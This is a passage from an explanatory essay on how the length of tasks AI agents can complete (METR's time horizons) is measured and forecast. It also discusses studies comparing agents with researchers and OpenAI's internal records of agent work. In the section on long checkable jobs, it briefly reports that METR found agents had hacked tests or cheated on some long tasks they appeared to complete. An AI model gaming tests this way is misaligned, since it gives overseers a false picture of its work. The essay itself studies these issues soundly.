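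Some forecasters therefore expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. In one version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling took 3.6 months, the following ones would take about 3.2 months, 2.9 months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. With a fixed doubling time, the horizon would keep growing but stay finite.

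A weaker argument for the same conclusion is that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at everything, would have an infinite horizon. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point for superintelligence to arrive. This argument is circular, because the steady trend might not lead to superintelligence. A superintelligence might also have a finite horizon, such as ten thousand years, which steady doubling would eventually reach.

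Human evidence is mixed on whether a short list of skills is enough for long tasks. Employers hire people for jobs that last years after a week-long work trial, and they wouldn't bother with trials if performance over a week were a poor guide to performance over a year. But Steve Newman thought his ten-year project demanded abilities that his four-month one had neither required nor taught. Short tests seem to predict much less about AI than about people. Agents can now pass many tests that resemble a work trial, but they can do far fewer of the jobs. METR's day-long tasks are also closer to a work trial than to an ordinary day at work, so an agent might reach a horizon of several months on them before it could be trusted with a typical week of work.

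METR's figures show growth in time horizons speeding up in recent years. A short list of skills would produce this speedup, but it would also happen if companies began spending much more on RL in 2024 and horizons then grew at a faster but steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI rises unevenly with task length, so an agent's horizon can grow quickly through one range of lengths and slowly through the next.

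Forecasts depend heavily on which side is right. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used METR's horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon needed for this from three years to one, and moved the expected date from late 2029 to mid-2028. If horizons double every four months, the lower threshold alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

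By August the group was looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of programming, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that strong disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth can lead to very different forecast dates. They turned instead to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and to AI companies' revenue.

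### Judgment, expertise, drift and time

All of these models treat a long task as many short ones, perhaps with a few extra skills. Long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. People who test agents have suggested four further reasons why agents fail at long tasks, each of which would need a different remedy.

One possible reason longer tasks are harder is that they require more judgment. A one-minute programming task might be a single database query, which is right or wrong. An eight-hour task usually involves design choices that are harder to score, and a month-long one may involve talking to the people who will use the result. METR's longest tasks are still scored by a program, but the agent has to decide which experiments to run and what to try next, and poor choices lower its score. If judgment is the obstacle, an agent should do much better when an experienced person makes the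 few important decisions and the agent does the rest.

Another possible reason is that longer tasks need narrower expertise. METR avoids long tasks that are just bundles of short ones, which may be why its long tasks need specialised knowledge, such as how to break codes or train neural networks. Models have extensive knowledge of both fields, so a lack of expertise probably explains little of METR's curve. It could explain much more of the failure in ordinary jobs, where often only a few colleagues have the necessary knowledge and it isn't on the internet. In that case an agent should improve as soon as someone writes the knowledge down for it.

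A third possibility is drift from the conditions of training. Ten hours into a job, a model trained mostly on hour-long tasks is reading millions of tokens of its own earlier work. It has rarely met text like this and may handle it badly. Language models also first learn to continue a text in the same vein, so an agent that has made several mistakes may keep making them. Earlier mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model in the workflow study still chose worse actions late in a long task when the researchers had corrected everything before them. The arithmetic chains support drift somewhat, because restarting the model partway brought its error rate back down, but the improvement could also come from having less to read after a restart. Drift should shrink as companies train on longer tasks, and restarting the model with good notes should help in the meantime.

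Finally, agents may manage their time and resources poorly. A person can write a five-minute script without a plan, but getting the best possible result from eight hours of machine-learning experiments means deciding how long to spend on each idea and when to drop it. Models are bad at estimating how long their own actions take, and they often persist with an approach that isn't working. METR's reviewers also found the opposite problem, with o1 giving up early in half of the failures they examined. Giving agents a clock and a budget would be an easy way to test how much of the difficulty comes from poor management of time and resources.

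More than one of these explanations could be true, and METR's curve can't separate them, because longer tasks involve more text and require more judgment, expertise and planning. But the explanations lead to different predictions about the month of work on the software library. If drift or time management is the main obstacle, an agent that can spend a month translating a large program should be almost ready for that work. If judgment is the main obstacle, translating the program would be little evidence that the agent could choose between users who want speed and users who want nothing to change.

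### Why people need so few projects

An engineer may run a month-long project fairly well after seeing two or three. If people do this by combining skills from short tasks, there is some reason to hope that AI can too. But combining skills is only one possible explanation for the engineer's ability.

The case for composition is that people bring existing skills to their first long project. A 25-year-old engineer has spent two decades making plans, trying again when they fail, and working out what other people want. Applying these skills to a long project therefore takes only a little practice.

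Alternatively, people may learn everything from few examples. A teenager can learn to drive in tens of hours, and driving is a short task with quick feedback. If that is the only reason people learn long projects quickly, their speed doesn't come from combining short skills, and a model that learns a millionth as efficiently, as Patel estimates, shouldn't be expected to learn long projects as quickly.

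People may also do much of their learning during the project. In the first week the engineer finds out which part of the library breaks most often, and in the second which users complain loudest. By the fourth week, the engineer knows things that no earlier training could have taught. METR's contractors took many times as long to change its software as its maintainers did, so knowledge picked up on the job must be very valuable. An agent whose weights stay fixed can keep notes, but it doesn't otherwise change. Patel has argued since 2025 that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and still held that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

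Experiments could separate these explanations fairly well. Differences in general efficiency should show up when people and models learn short, unfamiliar tasks. Learning on the job should make an engineer better in the fourth week of a project than in the first, so a researcher could replace the engineer halfway through with an equally skilled one and measure how much performance drops. If the newcomer does nearly as well after reading the first engineer's notes, an agent with good notes might too. Any human advantage on long tasks that these two tests didn't explain would be the best evidence for composition.

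People finish long projects after few examples, but often late, with a senior colleague checking their work, and over budget, as with the railways and bridges Flyvbjerg studied. Part of the gap between people and AI on long tasks comes from comparing an agent that works alone with a person who has help.

### Whether training on long tasks can teach judgment

If models can't learn judgment the way people do, developers might still teach it indirectly by rewarding success on long tasks that a program can check. If an agent has to build a working compiler over several days, a bad early design will make the later tests harder to pass. Training would then favour good designs, even though nobody had scored them. Small models trained on chained word problems learned the intermediate steps in much this way.

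That worked because nearly every mistake in the middle spoiled the final answer. But a compiler with a messy design may pass all the same tests as a clean one, and the difference appears only when someone changes the program a year later. A company would need to have the agent, or another one, extend the program several times, so that a messy design would hurt the results. This seems possible for software, but it is much less clear how anyone would do it for a business strategy.

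The other objection is that RL on long tasks is expensive. Ord guessed that an agent uses a million tokens to attempt a task of an hour and a half. If token use grows in proportion to task length, an attempt at a 40-hour task takes about 27 million. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would then use nearly 2.7 billion tokens for each success it can learn from, and a model that succeeds half the time would use about 53 million. Companies can therefore afford to train on tasks of a given length only when their models already succeed at them fairly often. A better pre-trained model helps because it succeeds more often before any RL at that length.

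Training on long tasks probably can't take a model far beyond what it can almost do already, but it can extend that limit one stage at a time, as the curriculum did for chained problems. Combining shorter skills would give each new generation of models its first few successes at a new length, and practice on whole tasks would make those successes reliable. From outside the company, this would look like a smooth rise in the length of tasks that models can complete, and the rise would stop at the length where developers ran out of tasks they could score.

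### What each model implies for forecasts

The table assumes that an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. It shows how many months agents would then need, under different assumptions, to handle tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The first four rows start from a doubling time of 3.6 months, Faisal's figure for the current pace. METR's figure of 89 days for models released since 2024 would give somewhat shorter times.

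| Assumption | Months to a year-long task |
|---|---|
| Steady doubling, 50% success | 20 |
| Steady doubling, 80% success, constant failure rate | 26 |
| Steady doubling, 80% success, tenfold gap as for Opus 4.6 | 32 |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last, 50% success | 16 |
| Doubling every 196 days, the average since 2019, 50% success | 36 |

All of these dates fall between early 2028 and late 2029, so for tasks like METR's, the disputed shape of the curve changes the date by well under two years. Under the subtask model, the date could be much later, because the doubling time depends on how fast companies can increase relevant practice. If judgment is the obstacle, none of these dates applies to the month of work on the library, because METR's tasks come with their goals already set.

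The most discussed forecasts of late 2026 hardly use horizons. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

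They then made several simple projections of when AI would replace the best human AI researchers. Extending the recent growth in research taste (roughly, skill at choosing what to investigate) gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. All of them now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

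These projections avoid the uncertainties of the time horizon, but they don't explain how AI gets from checkable tasks to vague ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress mostly think the difficulty comes after that, because data from other fields are slow to collect, and the report has no evidence on this. Tadepalli finds it plausible that vague tasks will hold AI back. The objection is a good one, but it applies more to the second forecast, for AI that beats experts in every field, than to the first, because much AI research produces a number that someone can check.

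Patel's change of mind depends on the same distinction. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, largely because models don't learn as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The new argument is that AI research may not require learning on the job, rather than that models can now do it. Mathematicians care about new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mostly cares whether a new training method works, and can find out by trying it.

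Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because the main ideas were already available. A persistent system that knows every neighbouring field could make many such connections without the judgment to found a new field. But Patel's argument applies only indirectly to the video editor or the engineer with the library. It depends on an automated researcher discovering how to build a system that learns as people do, and nobody knows whether that problem is well defined, with a score to improve, or vague.

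Two weeks later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040. But he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

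Many of those games take a person dozens of hours and require planning, exploration and recovery from mistakes. They also have rules that never change, let a player restart as often as needed, and usually make it obvious when the player has won. If an AI could beat them all, that would show that length alone is not a great obstacle. It could still be 2040 before AI can do jobs in which nobody can tell for a year whether the work was any good.

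## Tests that separate task length from clarity of feedback

Long tasks usually have unclear feedback, so a chart of task lengths can't show whether length or unclear feedback holds AI back. Separating the two requires tests on long tasks that are easy to check and short tasks that are hard to check. By the end of 2026, researchers had results for both kinds.

| Time a person needs | A program can check the result | People have to judge the result |
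|---|---|---|
| Minutes to an hour or so | Small programming jobs: leading models pass most of them | Choosing the better of two research proposals: the best model agreed with an expert 60% of the time, and other experts agreed about 77% of the time |
| Days, weeks or longer | Recreating a large program, proving the Riemann hypothesis: AI has done both | Designing a new test of AI abilities: METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful |

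Companies train most heavily on the kind of work in the top-left cell, and Claude Opus 4.6 already passed about 80% of METR's 70-minute tasks in early 2026, so tests in the other three cells are more informative.

### Long jobs that a program can check

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions, but does not yet assess, a November 2026 AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It describes the proof as made via Claude in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

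Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …. Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that at all its other zeros, the real part of *s* is one half. Mathematicians had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but checking could never cover them all.

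In a Lean proof, each step must follow from the rules of logic or from established results, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't. If the proof is of the Riemann hypothesis, a reader who trusts the kernel only has to confirm that the statement at the top matches the hypothesis. The statement is a few lines long, however long the proof is.

Nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, so the task has no length on METR's scale of human working time, though it was certainly long. But someone writing a Lean proof can split the theorem into many lemmas, which are smaller results used along the way, and the kernel can check each one separately. A mistake in the fortieth lemma is caught before anything else depends on it. The small models that trained on chained word problems got a reward only after the last answer. The kernel can't tell whether a correct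 lemma brings the theorem any closer, though, so the search still needs some way to judge whether it is making progress.

Much the same is true of large programs if someone has specified exactly what they should do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test built with Epoch AI. Agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they can find errors by running both versions on the same inputs. Agents can now finish MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. METR found that agents could also do days or weeks of expert work on finding security flaws and speeding up software, where progress is easy to verify. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

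METR found that agents had hacked the test or cheated in another way on some long tasks they seemed to have completed. An automatic check gives clear feedback only about what it measures.

Claude Mythos 5 is a useful case because METR saw it do both kinds of work. Before Anthropic released it in June 2026, METR (2026) gave it 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

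### The same model with and without a score

Two August 2026 studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme come close to a matched comparison. Both concern AI safety research and tested Claude Opus 4.8.

In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the agents had a score to improve. They tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, or asserting under pressure something the model otherwise treats as false. For each behavior, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then tried again, with access to the other copies' findings.

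The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method had covered:

*share closed* = (*new score* − *old score*) / (1 − *old score*)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on the third, the geometric mean is 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. An agent therefore gained little by doing well on only some tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

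The best method for each of the ten failures also improved the hidden test, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve, the gains did not carry over this way. Much of the success therefore depended on people having already built several good tests for each failure.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap and six human methods closed an average of 20%. Against the best human method, though, the agents' advantage was about 20%.

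The researchers also never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them. The agents had about 150 attempts at each failure, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is probably partly luck. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best of roughly four human ideas, which is about 20 attempts if they spread all 150 evenly over 48 hours. The agents' individual ideas were probably no better than the researchers', but the agents could test far more of them, at about $4 an hour compared with the researchers' $150.

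Chen and colleagues then ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human ideas. These did no better than 30 searches in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may already have ideas as good as those of experienced researchers. The starting idea might also hardly matter when a search can try 150 ideas. An earlier study by the same group, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also found that agents outperformed people on a well-defined research problem, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its supervisor.

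*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment where no such score exists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research projects, based on questions drawn from real ones. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, so comparing two proposals takes a person about 20 minutes at most.

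People found this hard too. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Sometimes one had misread the text, but more often they expected different experimental results or disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs that one researcher, after discussion, had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time.

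Of the 19 models tested, only Claude Fable 5 scored above the range expected from guessing. It matched the expert's choice 60% of the time when it reasoned as long as it could, and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Claude Opus 4.8, which had beaten the researchers' ideas in the other study, did no better than chance.

Some errors were quite basic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their scores by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. This bias may be a side effect of training that rewards a model for satisfying any request. Examples of the researchers' choices helped some models but not others, and the models' explanations suggest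 that they often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's 60% could be mostly luck. A model that guesses will typically score about five points above or below 50%, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably has some real skill, because its score also rose from 46% to 58% with more reasoning when it rated proposals one at a time. Of the five models compared, only Fable 5 gained from more reasoning in both formats.

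The gap between models and people is more certain than any single model's score. Allowing for both sample sizes, the true gap between Fable 5 and the experts is probably between 4 and 30 points, though the range should be somewhat wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs. The answer key also consists of the researchers' opinions about which projects would succeed, so if they were wrong, a model with better judgment would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

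The two studies differ in more than clarity of feedback, because an agent in the first could keep trying, while a model in TASTE had to choose from the text alone. But the chance to keep trying is part of what clear feedback provides. Someone who can test 150 ideas in two days doesn't need to know beforehand which is best, but someone whose experiment lasts a year does, even if the result will be clear. Chen and colleagues expect agents to face this problem too, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and testing a fix would then take many long runs.

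### Long jobs without a clear check

The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues at METR covers abilities that matter for AI research, and some of its tasks have no automatic score. In one of these, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

In the other, models designed new evaluations, meaning tests of what an AI can do, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Designing a good evaluation takes an unusual amount of judgment. The tasks must be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, the scoring must resist cheating, and the results must reflect abilities that people care about. A designer may not discover that the results don't reflect those abilities until months after people have started using the evaluation.

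In the same account, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This more favourable result can be true alongside the other if the bar is a standard for competent work and usefulness requires more than competence. For example, a design could be sensible and complete but measure something METR already measures. The change over one year is substantial, but it is based on two verbal ratings, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

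*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested two parts of research separately in political economy, the study of how politics and economics affect each other. It compared recent models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Textbooks contain agreed rules for designing a study, such as how to ensure two groups are comparable, and a reader can check a design against them within minutes. There are far fewer rules for choosing a question worth answering, and opinions of a question tend to change after someone has answered it.

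### Messy tasks

A task can have an automatic score and still be unclear in other ways. In 2025 METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including whether resources were limited, whether the problem was new, and whether the environment changed during the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. But their results improved over time at about the same rate on both, with no sign of levelling off on the messier ones.

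When METR's researchers read failed attempts, they also noticed that agents struggled most where they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information they needed. This agrees with the ratings, although both come from models released up to early 2025. A program still scored every one of these tasks at the end, so the analysis supports a narrower claim, that agents were improving at messy work with a defined end point.

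In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. METR's tasks were both easier and more verifiable, so feedback alone can't explain the difference. Nearly every comparison of this kind has the same problem, because researchers rarely hold everything else constant. To do so with the software library, they could give an agent two versions of the job, one with exact speed targets and one that asks only for what users would find better.

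### A limit or a delay

These results suggest that unclear feedback is a bigger obstacle for current models than length. Agents can do weeks of work on a program if every part can be compared with an original, but nearly all models do no better than chance at a 20-minute choice between two research plans. An inability to make such short judgments could also explain failures on long, vague jobs, without assuming that models lack a separate skill for long projects.

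People don't make these judgments very reliably either. Suppose a project depends on ten choices, and a choice counts as right if experts agree with it. A researcher who is right 77% of the time would get all ten right only 7% of the time, and a model at 60% would do so less than 1% of the time. People who finish such projects must therefore often notice bad choices and reverse them, a skill TASTE doesn't measure. An agent good at this could make up for quite poor initial judgment if the signs of a bad choice appeared early enough.

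The main reply from people who expect fast progress is that vague tasks are merely some months behind clear ones. Suppose agents can handle messy tasks only 1/*r* as long as the clean tasks they can handle, and both lengths double every *T* months. Then the delay is:

*delay* = *T* × log₂ *r*

If agents can only complete messy tasks a quarter as long as the clearly defined tasks they can complete, and both lengths double every four months, messy tasks lag by eight months. Even a tenfold difference means a delay of only about 13 months. The delay stays the same however long the tasks become, so agents would be able to take on a vague month-long project about a year after a clearly defined one.

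METR's messiness analysis supports this reply, since it found similar rates of improvement on both sorts of task. Progress in evaluation design also supports it. Hall and Myers also mention an analysis that claims AI's ability to direct its own experimental research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert's. But experiments produce results, so this analysis may measure progress on tasks with clearer feedback.

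TASTE provides some evidence against a constant delay. The models in the test came out between October 2025 and August 2026, and during the first half of that period METR's estimate of the longest time horizon rose from about five hours to at least 16. Yet only one model in the test scored above chance, and only narrowly. If the delay were constant, scores should eventually rise, but the test is too small to detect a slow rise. Reliably telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 55% of the time takes about 800 pairs.

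Researchers can build larger tests if they accept a narrower question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from papers submitted to a leading conference, along with the reviewers' ratings of how sound the methods were. A sound proposal may not be worth a year's work, so a model could do well on this test without having good research taste.

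Whether the delay stays constant depends mostly on what improves judgment. If judgment improves as a by-product of training on checkable tasks, the delay could stay constant. If it improves mainly through practice on judgments themselves, people have to supply the answers. Researchers spent about 90 hours on the TASTE ratings and produced 92 usable pairs, about an hour each. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, a million pairs would cost about $150 million. That is much less than the $1 billion a year that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments. But the work would take 500 researchers a full year, and a field as small as AI safety might struggle to spare them.

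## What records of AI agents at work show

A model that picks the better of two research proposals only 60% of the time can still be useful if a person chooses the proposal and the model does the rest. Researchers at AI companies already divide their work in roughly this way, and some of these companies began publishing records of it in 2026. The records cover real jobs, with vague requests, unfamiliar code and people who change their minds, but they are much harder to interpret than test results.

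### Inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes how the company's research staff have used coding agents since January. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. OpenAI announced that it now had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

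OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how each task that a researcher gave to an agent had turned out, then grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people doing the same work. It also left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. A request to repair a crashing script usually has a clear outcome, but a request to suggest a research direction may not have one for months. The success rates therefore mostly describe work with clear feedback.

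Within that part, success generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But agents still needed a lot of steering, and more as tasks got more complex. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research activities. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Some teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

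High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens OpenAI counted. That share is a poor measure of influence, though, because planning takes very few tokens. An agent that writes 5,000 lines of code produces far more text than one that uses two sentences to persuade a researcher to drop a project. The figure does support OpenAI's description, in which people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

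### Half of the three-hour tasks

OpenAI published a second study in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The table gives the success rates that EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need (estimated) | March | October |
|---|---|---|
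| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In both March and October, agents finished more of the longer tasks than they would have if each were two of the shorter ones in a row, with independent chances of failure. On that assumption, they would have finished about 5% in March and 21% in October. METR's data have the same pattern. One explanation is that some kinds of work are easy for agents at any length. Another is that people may give an agent a whole day's work only when it looks routine.

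The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Watching a training run can take a person hours, but what happens in the third hour hardly depends on what the person did in the first. Serving code has to fit into a large system that other people are also changing.

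A program can check much of that code by comparing a model's answers before and after a change and measuring the speed. Companies have also trained their models more heavily on code than on almost anything else. So the 25% doesn't fit well with the idea that clear feedback makes a task easy for AI. The models may lack knowledge of a particular company's machines and software, which no public training data contain. An engineer improving a software library also depends on this kind of knowledge.

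OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone. A different mix of tasks could raise the average success rate a lot even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose researchers assign only monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the requests to half, the average success rate rises from 36% to 52%. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

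Researchers value agents that fail more than half the time. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices, up 62% in a month, though part of that rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. Nobody had to make this trade, so the exact numbers mean little, but the answer makes sense if a failed attempt takes only a few minutes to check and throw away. OpenAI nevertheless says that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

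### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

These success rates are far lower than METR's horizons would suggest. On the sort of curve that METR fits, an agent with a 50% horizon of a working week should finish more than 80% of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes this comparison central to his argument that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what agents can do now and how fast they are improving. He attributes this partly to selection, since a test needs tasks that a program can mark, and most real work can't be marked that way.

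Naam computes each ratio in three steps. First, Naam finds the task length at which agents inside a company succeed 80% of the time (the 80% horizon), using OpenAI's November study and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Second, Naam estimates the 80% horizon that benchmarks imply. This estimate converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons, rather than using METR's measurements directly. Third, Naam divides the benchmark horizon by the company's.

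For the most capable models on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google.

| Benchmark or forecast horizon (80% success) | Divided by OpenAI's | Divided by Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
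| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from ECI, for the leading models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The choice of model alone changes the ratio about fourfold. Comparing OpenAI's staff with a model they may not have been using reveals little about benchmarks, so 33 and 41 are the fairer numbers.

Naam has since responded to several objections, including that ECI may not be the right measure. Converting from one index to another is risky here because horizons grow exponentially. If the converted horizon is wrong by two doublings, the ratio is wrong by a factor of four. The 26.7-hour horizon looks too long. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of that, as METR has usually found, then its 80% horizon is four to ten hours, or 20 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

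The gap also appears without ECI. METR estimated an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That is six times what OpenAI's staff were getting from newer models in the autumn. The conversion may still have inflated the gap.

A second objection is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to find a software bug when the fault is in a chip. If 15% of requests were impossible, the agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is affected much less, because with 15% impossible the agent would need to succeed at only 59% of the others.

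The time estimates may not be comparable either. METR bases its times on newcomers to a project, who took five to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers in METR's comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a job it estimates at 12 minutes could be a one- to four-hour task on METR's scale. That would account for most of a 33-fold gap. Naam would then also be right about the practical point, since an employer wants to know how much of an experienced employee's day the agent can take over.

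The researchers' choice of tasks could bias the result in either direction. People probably avoid giving agents work that seems hopeless, which would make the agents look better than they are. But trying an agent takes very little of a researcher's time, so people may also give agents unpromising tasks that they would never give to a colleague, which would make the agents look worse.

Naam also claims that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast, and that the gap is therefore widening. This depends heavily on measuring the horizon at an 80% success rate. If we treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's curve through their success rates, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than the current pace on benchmarks. On the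 same curves, the 80% horizon hardly moved, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

Two points are not much to fit a curve to, and the March figures in particular could be far off, but the October estimate is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The two horizons would behave this way if agents were getting better at long tasks while a fairly constant share of requests failed for other reasons, such as being impossible or lacking some essential detail. Forecasters would then need the 50% horizon to see most of the progress and the 80% horizon to see why people can't leave the agents alone.

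### Why emails still take up people's time

Epoch AI raised this puzzle before these records existed, in a 2025 essay called *Where's my ten minute AGI?* The best model then had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Epoch AI pointed out that most emails take less time than that to write, yet billions of people still write them. Slow adoption could explain some of this, but the essay gives three reasons why a measured horizon overstates how much work AI can take over.

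A horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. If researchers had measured horizons on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have appeared able to work for hours or days. But at the time of the essay, the best systems completed only a little over 40% of a set of simple computer chores that took people a median of 112 seconds. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which is a small part of the economy.

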